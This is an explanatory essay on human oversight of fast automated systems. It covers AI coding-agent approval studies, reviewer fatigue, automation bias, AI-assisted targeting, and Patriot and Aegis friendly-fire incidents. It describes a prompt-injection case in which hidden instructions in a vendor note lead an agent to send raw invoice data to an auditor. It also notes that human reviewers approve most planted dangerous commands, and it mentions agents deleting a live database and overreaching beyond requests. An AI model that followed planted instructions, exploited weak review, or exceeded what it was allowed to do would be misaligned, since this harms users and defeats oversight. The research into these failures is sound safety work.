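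Cancelling trades can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $15 during a crash and sells them elsewhere at $30. If an exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm owes 1,000 shares that it doesn't have. Once the price is back at $40, buying them costs $10,000 more than the firm received. FOW reports that firms considered the risk of cancelled trades when deciding what to do after their automatic systems shut down. This risk may therefore have discouraged some of them from buying when the market needed buyers.

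FINRA has since moved away from cancelling trades. FINRA (2022) proposed to make its rules permanent and to limit the circumstances in which it reviews trades. It now reviews few trades during normal hours because a separate system keeps most trades within a band of acceptable prices.

### Finding the mistake in time

An undo function is useful only if somebody notices the mistake while it still works. If a mistake takes time R to find and time U to reverse, people can undo it only if

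R + U < W

where W is the time during which reversal remains possible. Suppose an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the owner has 48 hours to restore it. Staff who return at 9 a.m. on Monday come back after 63 hours, which is 15 hours too late. Railway emails customers a link for restoring the data, but this helps only if somebody reads the email over the weekend.

Many companies could review an agent's actions in batches, perhaps every evening, instead of one by one as they happen. Reviewers would then not have to respond as fast as the agent acts, as long as the actions can still be reversed at the time of review. They would have just as many actions to review, though reviewing similar ones together may save some time on each.

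Mistakes also spread before anyone reviews them. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price at 9 a.m. and another program uses it to send 6 invoices a minute. By 5 p.m., 2,880 customers have received a wrong invoice. Correcting the price takes seconds, but the company has to contact all of them, and some may already have paid. Nannini and colleagues therefore think that review after the event may not be enough for irreversible actions such as payments and emails to outsiders.

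Releasing a change in stages limits this kind of damage. A company with 100,000 customers might apply an agent's change to 1,000 of them, wait a day, and continue only if nothing goes wrong. A fault that would affect every customer then reaches only 1% of them. Rare faults are harder to catch this way. If a fault affects one customer in 2,000, it has only a 39% chance of affecting anyone in the first group. A day may also be too short a wait, since a mistake in a tax calculation might not show up until the end of the year. Some actions, such as deleting a single database or launching an interceptor, can't be done in stages.

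### When slowing down means losing

Delaying a machine's actions does little harm if nobody else can profit from the delay. A company whose agent waits an hour before deleting a database usually loses very little, but a trading firm that takes an extra second to withdraw an outdated offer loses money to faster firms. If it offers to sell 1,000 shares at $20.00 each and news raises their value to $20.05, a faster trader can buy them before the firm withdraws the offer, and the firm loses $50. If this happens 200 times a day, it loses $10,000. The firm could protect itself by offering worse prices, but then its customers would go elsewhere.

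A delay that applies to everyone on an exchange avoids this problem, but exchanges also compete with each other. When the SEC approved IEX's application to become an exchange, Fortune (2016) reported that Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS had vigorously opposed it. *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* notes that the large exchanges have not adopted reforms such as batch auctions. A regulator could require every exchange in its country to adopt them.

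An army whose weapons wait for human approval could lose a battle to one whose weapons don't. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), which argues for binding rules on autonomous weapons, concedes that their military value is hard to give up while arms control is weak.

But if both armies remove the delay, their leaders may lose control of what happens next. The article quotes Jürgen Altmann's 2004 warning that autonomous weapons would create "strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them". Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with weapons that return fire automatically. One ship's sensors mistake a harmless drone for an attack, and the ship fires at the other navy. The other navy's weapons respond to this real attack, and the first ship's weapons fire back. If each response takes 5 seconds, there could be 36 in the 3 minutes that the missile warnings in Postol's timeline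 took to reach a base. Leaders who expect this also have a reason to strike first in a crisis. The sinking of a ship can't be reversed, unlike the worst trades in a market, which an exchange can cancel that evening.

*Stepping back from the brink* therefore supports a legal obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Governments would negotiate this obligation under a United Nations weapons convention. If all sides accept the same delay, it puts none of them at a disadvantage. The article argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits.

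Governments would struggle to check whether others were complying. Whether a missile waits for a person's approval depends on its software, which an inspector can't check by counting launchers. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too. A financial exchange doesn't have this problem because every order has to pass through its own computers.

A war also might not escalate so quickly. Software can decide in a fraction of a second, but an Al Hussein missile took 6 to 7 minutes to arrive, and every force eventually runs out of weapons. The danger is greater when forces are close together, as in the strait, or when the attacks are on computer networks. Automatic defences may even reduce the pressure on leaders, since a government whose defences have stopped an attack has less need to retaliate at once.

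A narrower agreement might allow weapons to intercept incoming missiles automatically but require a human decision before they attack crews or territory. This would preserve speed where it matters most. It would not prevent a system from misidentifying a friendly aircraft as a missile, as Patriot did in 2003. A government would also have to trust that its rival's "defensive" weapons could not attack on their own.

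## Asking a person to approve each action

A treaty that requires a human decision before every attack and a coding agent that asks for approval before running each command both put a person in the loop, because the machine proposes an action and waits for an answer. This solves the latency problem wherever the delay is acceptable, but it doesn't solve the volume problem.

Whether approvals are real reviews depends on the share of harmful requests that the person refuses and the share of harmless requests that the person approves. Someone who refuses everything stops every harmful action but makes the machine useless. Researchers can't measure either rate from a log of approvals alone, because 500 approvals look the same whether a careful person checked 500 harmless actions or a careless one clicked 500 times. They therefore have to plant harmful requests and see whether people refuse them.

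### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

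The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a machine reviewer that can block an agent's actions, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

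Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers added so few because they refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If people who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth request, that would explain part of the drop.

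Asking two people to approve each command would still let most dangerous commands through. Even if their decisions were independent, at least one of them would refuse only about 25% of dangerous commands (1 − 0.864²). In practice, they would read the same text and probably overlook the same things.

The study has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer whose live database is at risk has more reason to read carefully, though people who know they are being evaluated also usually take more care. Each tester was given only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more watchful after a fright. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in an article announcing that the classifier would become the default for most users. The article doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the study, so the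 two can't be compared on false alarms.

These problems probably don't reverse the difference between 13.6% and 89%, but they are a good reason not to treat 13.6% as the rate for developers in general. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What people approve in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if 1% of an agent's commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of them.

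A more telling figure is that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan comes up once or a few times in a task, describes the work in ordinary language, and arrives before the agent has done anything, so it is easy to refuse, and the user has an opinion about it. Many of these rejections presumably reflect taste or a misunderstood request rather than danger. The rate is therefore some evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

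Many users avoid individual approval requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and some users have granted standing permissions broad enough to cover almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak review by users contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which some programmers call "YOLO mode". The paper argues that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session.

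Similarly, Cummings and colleagues report that Patriot missile defence crews typically leave the system in automatic mode instead of approving each launch.

### What the request reveals

In 31 of the 105 reports, the request did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code in that script. Studying the request for longer doesn't reveal the danger, because the script's code isn't on the screen.

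The danger may also lie in something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this auditor, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is ordinary. Nothing in the request looks wrong unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

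To test what people need to see, Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20. Each person judged 12 requests, six of them harmful. The groups saw different amounts of information:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
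| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Spelling out the combined effect seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may not have helped at all. The fuller screens took about twice as long to read, and people using them refused slightly more harmless requests. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the fuller screens.

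Given only a short description, these volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks were different, but a likely reason is that half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, so people soon learned to watch for them. In ordinary use, a harmful request may come after dozens or hundreds of harmless ones. Experiments with many harmful requests therefore probably make human reviewers look better than they are.

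*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about 8 seconds on each decision.

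Their answers depended heavily on the action. In this group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read recent bank transactions, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since someone might be glad of a phone call they hadn't thought to ask for. The results suggest that people can distinguish between actions when they understand the consequences.

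Yan also tested whether people become stricter when they get fewer requests. In another group, a model approved eight routine actions, and people reviewed only the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. Fewer requests didn't make people more careful, though they had little time to get tired in such a short session.

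*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they read an agent's full history as a list of steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. The paper suggests this may be partly because the display put green check marks beside requirements, including some the agent hadn't met.

### Attention and trust in the machine

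Psychologists have studied how attention declines since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to report it. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. The task resembles approving an agent's commands in that the important event is rare and looks much like everything around it.

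Time pressure also makes people miss things. In the X-ray screening experiment in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people gave the right answer 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. Most of the difference came from items they failed to find. An automated aid didn't improve accuracy, which was 86.3% with the aid and 88.3% without it.

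A second difficulty is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Cummings and colleagues write that it can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine didn't warn them, or to follow a wrong recommendation. In a 1994 study they cite, commercial pilots often accepted computer-generated flight plans that were significantly worse than they could have been.

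*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) measured how much people defer to a machine when they are short of time. The 129 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether both photos showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and could change their own answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

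On their own, people were right 65.3% of the time. With the system's help, they were right 78.9% of the time, but the system alone would have been right about 92% of the time. People rejected many of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones.

After people saw a wrong answer from the system, their accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level if they had seen the faces for 2 seconds, by 45% at 5 seconds and by 31% at 10 seconds. The differences between viewing times may be due to chance, because the system made only two errors in each condition. Confidence seemed to matter more. People switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of the cases where they had marked their own as a guess, compared with 7% of those where they had marked it as "definitely" right. A reviewer who doesn't understand a command is much like someone guessing about a face.

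Reducing interruptions and simplifying tasks may not stop people from relying too much on automated advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns about prescription errors. Correct warnings greatly reduced the number of errors, but participants missed errors when the software gave no warning and followed some warnings that were clinically wrong. The researchers had expected interruptions and harder tasks to make this worse, but neither did.

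### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than tiredness, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a task, the people in charge get less practice at it and know less about what is going on. They are then least able to step in during the rare emergencies their employer kept them on to handle. A programmer who approves an agent's code for a year, for example, may lose the ability to tell whether the code is good.

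They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it to train the next version. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then read even less carefully.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits the idea that people get worse during a session. For the lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on evidence from other uses of AI, such as early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and on programmers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. This evidence makes the claim plausible but doesn't show how much skill a person loses by approving an agent's actions, and the feedback loop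 is a hypothesis.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the task is running. This difference doesn't rule out adaptation. In Anthropic's earlier data, experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often than new ones, which could mean they had learned when to look.

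Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and employers, and some have more support than others.

- **Deciding first.** The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's. Hua's participants did exactly this, and many still gave up correct answers. The experiment had no group that skipped the step, so it may have helped a little.
- **Breaks and rotation.** These should help if people tire during a session. But Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh, so rest alone would leave most of the problem in place.
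- **Planted errors.** An employer occasionally inserts a known mistake, and a reviewer who misses it gets a break or more training. Anthropic's study shows that this can reveal poor review. It doesn't show that reviewers improve afterward.
- **Practice without the machine.** People regularly do the underlying work themselves. Cummings and colleagues describe a related idea, turning automation off for part of each hour, and cite studies in which varying the amount of automation improved performance.
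- **Separate roles.** The person who approves an action should not be someone who benefits from its going ahead. This deals with a conflict of interest that no change to the screen can remove.

Employers could also check whether reviewers have started approving faster even though the work hasn't changed. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure, perhaps by waiting ten seconds before they click. They also acknowledge that users tend to dislike systems that force them to think harder. The study of prescribing software reports that the interventions tested so far have had little success, even those meant to make people verify the software's advice.

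### Approving targets in war

Military software can propose targets faster than people can investigate them. An officer still has to approve each attack, so these systems are not autonomous weapons. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that this approval can become a façade.

Their main example is Israel's bombing of Gaza, as described by anonymous sources in the magazines +972 and Local Call. One source said that automation had raised production "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day". Another, who worked with a system called Lavender, described spending about 20 seconds on each person it had marked, only to check that the target was male. According to the same reports, Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with little or no connection to a militant group.

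If these accounts are accurate, the check could not have caught most of the errors. A man with no connection to a militant group would pass it as easily as a commander. About 10 of every 100 men Lavender marked would be the wrong people, and the reviewer would approve all 10.

The lack of time was also partly due to policy. One source said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues call this kind of time pressure "induced", because commanders could relieve it by accepting fewer targets per day. They add that an officer who overrules the software may be blamed if that turns out badly, while one who follows bad advice can blame the software.

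In other cases, the time pressure is unavoidable. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and some people hope that AI could detect launches sooner and give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that somebody would have to check the AI's warning, since a single false alarm could start a nuclear war. If software detects a launch 3 minutes sooner but people need 5 minutes to check the warning, leaders have 2 minutes less to decide.

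The most recent example is Maven, a targeting system from the American software company Palantir. US forces used it in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One person reviewing 1,000 targets one at a time over those 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each.

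That figure can't be used to work out how long each review took, because the number of reviewers is not public. Twenty people working in parallel around the clock could have spent 29 minutes on each target, and 100 people could have spent almost two and a half hours. Planners may also have approved many fixed targets, such as air bases, long before the war. But human approval is not reassuring by itself. At the 20 seconds per target described in Gaza, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours.

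On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission that reported 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, his statement does not establish what that person knew or how long they had to decide.

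The Pentagon has not published its findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says an investigation began in March, and Newsweek reported that the results were still unreleased on November 26. Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in an internal review. Erfan's newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises their account, in which flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. The headline mentions only AI, but the officials did not single it out. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

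If the images were out of date, more time to study them might not have saved the school. The reviewer would have needed a recent image or another independent source, and the authority to hold the strike until it arrived. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The added AI checks may catch outdated information, but they also give reviewers another machine to rely on.

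### Fewer and clearer decisions

Approval works best when people make few decisions, each decision matters, and they can understand what they are approving. People can make fewer decisions by checking an agent's work at intervals instead of after every step. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that chooses these intervals to minimise the total time a task takes, including the time to find and redo mistakes.

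A simplified version shows why an intermediate number of checks is best. Suppose a task has 30 steps of 30 seconds each, every step has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a check takes 20 seconds. If a check finds a mistake, the agent repeats everything since the last check. With a check after every k steps, the expected time in seconds is

T = (30/k) × (30k + 20) / 0.97^k

| Check after | Expected time | Expected number of checks |
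|---|---|---|
| Every step | 26 minutes | 31 |
| Every 5 steps | 20 minutes | 7 |
| All 30 steps | 38 minutes | 2.5 |

Checking every five steps is the fastest of the three, and the person has to concentrate only about seven times. The example assumes that checks always find mistakes and that the agent can redo its work, so it applies to drafting a spreadsheet but not to sending a payment, which needs a check beforehand.

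Zhou and colleagues tested their own model on 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took 13.54% less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks. These results don't show that people would catch dangerous actions more often.

A request to approve a dangerous action has to state the consequence. If the PocketOS agent's delete command had produced the message "This will permanently delete the live customer database and all its backups", most people could have refused it quickly and without technical knowledge. If the company deletes a live database only twice a year, the person who receives the message won't have a habit of clicking "approve" and can take the time to call a colleague.

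A company might require a person's approval only for the agent's initial plan and for actions such as deleting a database, making a large payment or messaging thousands of customers. It would then depend on software to recognise these actions and describe them correctly. This is fairly easy for a command that deletes a database, but much harder for an email with report.csv attached, because the file name doesn't show what data is being sent.

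## Letting the machine act while a person can stop it

If a missile-defense crew has to approve every interceptor launch, it may still be checking the target when the incoming missile lands. Crews therefore often work "on the loop", where the system fires unless someone stops it, even if the operator has misread the screen or looked away.

Patriot is the best-documented example, because it shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the system in the late 1970s and later helped the Army study what had gone wrong.

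### How Patriot divides the work

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a set of launchers and a control station. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) describes the two main jobs in the station. The tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant helps identify them and fires the missiles. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

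The software classifies an object by its speed, path and altitude, and by its reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. Friendly aircraft carry a device that answers this signal with a code. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, sets out how the system's two modes work from there:

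| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and classify | The radar finds an object and the software classifies it. The crew adds outside information. | The same |
| Judge the threat | The crew works out whether the object is hostile and a valid target. | The same, if the crew has time |
| Decide to fire | Nothing launches until an operator authorises it. | The system launches unless an operator stops it. |
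| After launch | An operator can abort the missile in flight. | The same |

On paper, then, the modes differ only in what happens if nobody acts at the third stage.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers had good reason to leave most of the work to a computer, because the system would have fired only in a nuclear war and no friendly aircraft fly that high. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft that its software can misclassify as missiles. The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode, but they switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War to engage Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles.

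Bertuccelli's timeline helps explain why. It allows 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify it and identify the target, and 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, so a crew might manage a single missile that flies for three or four minutes. But if eight missiles arrive together and the officer verifies them one at a time, verification alone takes 80 seconds to 8 minutes. Hawley also considers intercepting a ballistic missile too complex and fast for people to take part in each step. He supports a high level of automation against large attacks, when a crew that kept intervening could be overwhelmed.

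### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) explains that the Patriot system's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

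Several faults had combined. The Tornado's IFF system wasn't working, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and was much broader than the threat from Iraq required. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a simpler type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

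Captain Ben Martinez, a Patriot battery commander, told FlightGlobal that crews were not allowed to engage an unknown aircraft in a flight corridor, even if its IFF had failed. This rule didn't protect the Tornado because the software had classified it as a missile and the crew applied the rules for missiles.

Official accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The Ministry may have counted from an earlier point, but neither source explains the difference. The difference matters because the British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

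American investigators found no negligence. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules.

### The F/A-18

After this incident, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a battery could fire. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. What the launchers would do now depended on two settings:

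| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

Ordering the launchers to ready was therefore safe in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it amounted to an order to fire at any missile the system was already tracking.

On April 2, 2003, two American F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq when Patriot reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false target to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own sensor but found one of the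 F/A-18s instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command's summary of its investigation differs from Hawley's account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and the command post all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and each report made the others more confident. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. Both accounts trace the launch to an order from the command post, but only Hawley's explains it as a misunderstanding. His is more detailed, and his team read documents from the inquiries, but the full inquiry reports are classified, so outsiders can't determine which account is right.

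Central Command's account points to a different problem. Matching reports are reassuring only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of two radars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a false missile. Both will be wrong once in a million times if their errors are independent, but they may both be wrong almost once in a thousand times if the same interference affects them.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he didn't abort the missile after launch, though Central Command later said it had disciplined nobody. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair. He doubts the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an F/A-18, so they had no clear reason to abort the missile even though they could have.

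### Two mistakes in 11 engagements

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, and three aircrew died. The error rate was 18% per engagement, which suggests that the software was bad at telling aircraft from missiles, but it was much lower per flight. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, points out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,500 flights.

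Both figures are correct, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft is

F × f / (F × f + M)

where F is the number of friendly flights, f is the chance that a flight ends in a mistaken engagement, and M is the number of enemy missiles, assuming that the system engages all of them. With 41,000 flights, a chance of 1 in 20,500 and 9 missiles, the share is 2/11, or 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, it would have been 2/902, or about 0.2%. To get the share down to 1% with only 9 missiles, the system could make no more than one mistake in about 450,000 flights.

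Two incidents are too few to measure an error rate precisely, but the calculation supports the board's main criticism. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

### Why the crews trusted the system

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's 2007 account of the laboratory's answer begins years before the war, when designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators without finding out whether people could do them. Tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but the developers didn't fully fix this, and the warnings didn't reach the people who trained the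 crews.

Patriot's apparent success in 1991 made the Army more confident in it. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and commanders often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Patriot crews in 2003 therefore mostly did what the Army had taught them.

This account also vindicates Hawley, who had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. The British inquiry criticised the same training, and the Defense Science Board noted that crews had learned to trust the software.

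The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, and training them with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises", events nobody has told the crew to expect. It also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that weak links between air-defence systems could leave a battery "very much alone".

These problems were hard to fix. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a new command post, and Hawley reports that similar mistakes were still all too frequent. By 2017, crews had learned to question the system's classifications, and the Army had added cases like those of 2003 to their training. Yet Hawley wrote that the same kinds of incident still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

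Hawley concluded that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". But his evidence comes mainly from one system, whose crews he says were undertrained, so it doesn't show that highly trained people would fail too. He names air traffic control and aircraft carrier decks as places where people stay reliable in complex and unpredictable conditions. Still, an army that can't train its crews to that standard shouldn't count on them to catch the machine's mistakes.

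### The cost of holding fire

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to get that permission. In Hawley's view, the restriction took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop.

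According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot certainly stopped eight of the nine earlier missiles and probably stopped the ninth, and none of them caused any damage or deaths.

A simple calculation explains why a crew might keep using automatic mode even if they knew that it made mistakes. If an interceptor always hits its target, firing saves more lives than it costs when

p × L > (1 − p) × A

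where p is the chance that the target is really a missile, L is the number of people it would kill, and A is the number who would die in a friendly aircraft. If the missile would kill 100 people and the aircraft carries 2, the crew should fire whenever p is above about 2%. Bertuccelli suggests that this imbalance may help explain why crews still used automatic mode despite problems with the radar.

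But this formula assumes that the crew must fire immediately or not at all. The crew in the Tornado case might have learned more by waiting. Suppose a ten-second wait would let a crew identify half of all friendly aircraft but lower the chance of stopping a real missile by 5 percentage points. With the same numbers of lives at stake, waiting loses an average of 5p lives and saves 1 − p, so it saves lives overall only if p is below about 17%.

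The chance that a target is real also depends on its type. Patriot units engaged ten targets as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were real. The only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is not much evidence, but the British inquiry also thought the definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad. The Army could have kept automatic fire against ballistic missiles and required more checks before a crew fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile. That would have prevented the Tornado's loss while giving up less protection than withdrawing all authority to fire. It wouldn't have saved the F/A-18, which was engaged as a ballistic missile.

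### Other missile defences

How much a crew can do depends largely on how close the threat is. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship from missiles that have passed its other defences. Only seconds remain by then, so once the crew has switched it to automatic, it can search, track and fire without further approval. Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based radar and missile system, works at longer range, and its crew can either order each launch or let the system fire at targets that meet preset conditions. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and does not intercept those heading for open ground, so its operators, who normally authorise the launches, have fewer decisions to make.

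A slower system with more people in charge can still fire on the wrong target. On December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the first jet's crew ejected before it crashed, and that the second missile missed. The ship's team had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and the Navy later spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

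A person, the captain, had decided to fire, and the Navy's investigation called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The people around him didn't correct the mistake. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

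This is discouraging for Patriot's redesign. In 2006 the Army tested a command post, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, that was meant to take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control station. More people can bring more information, but they also have to share it in time.

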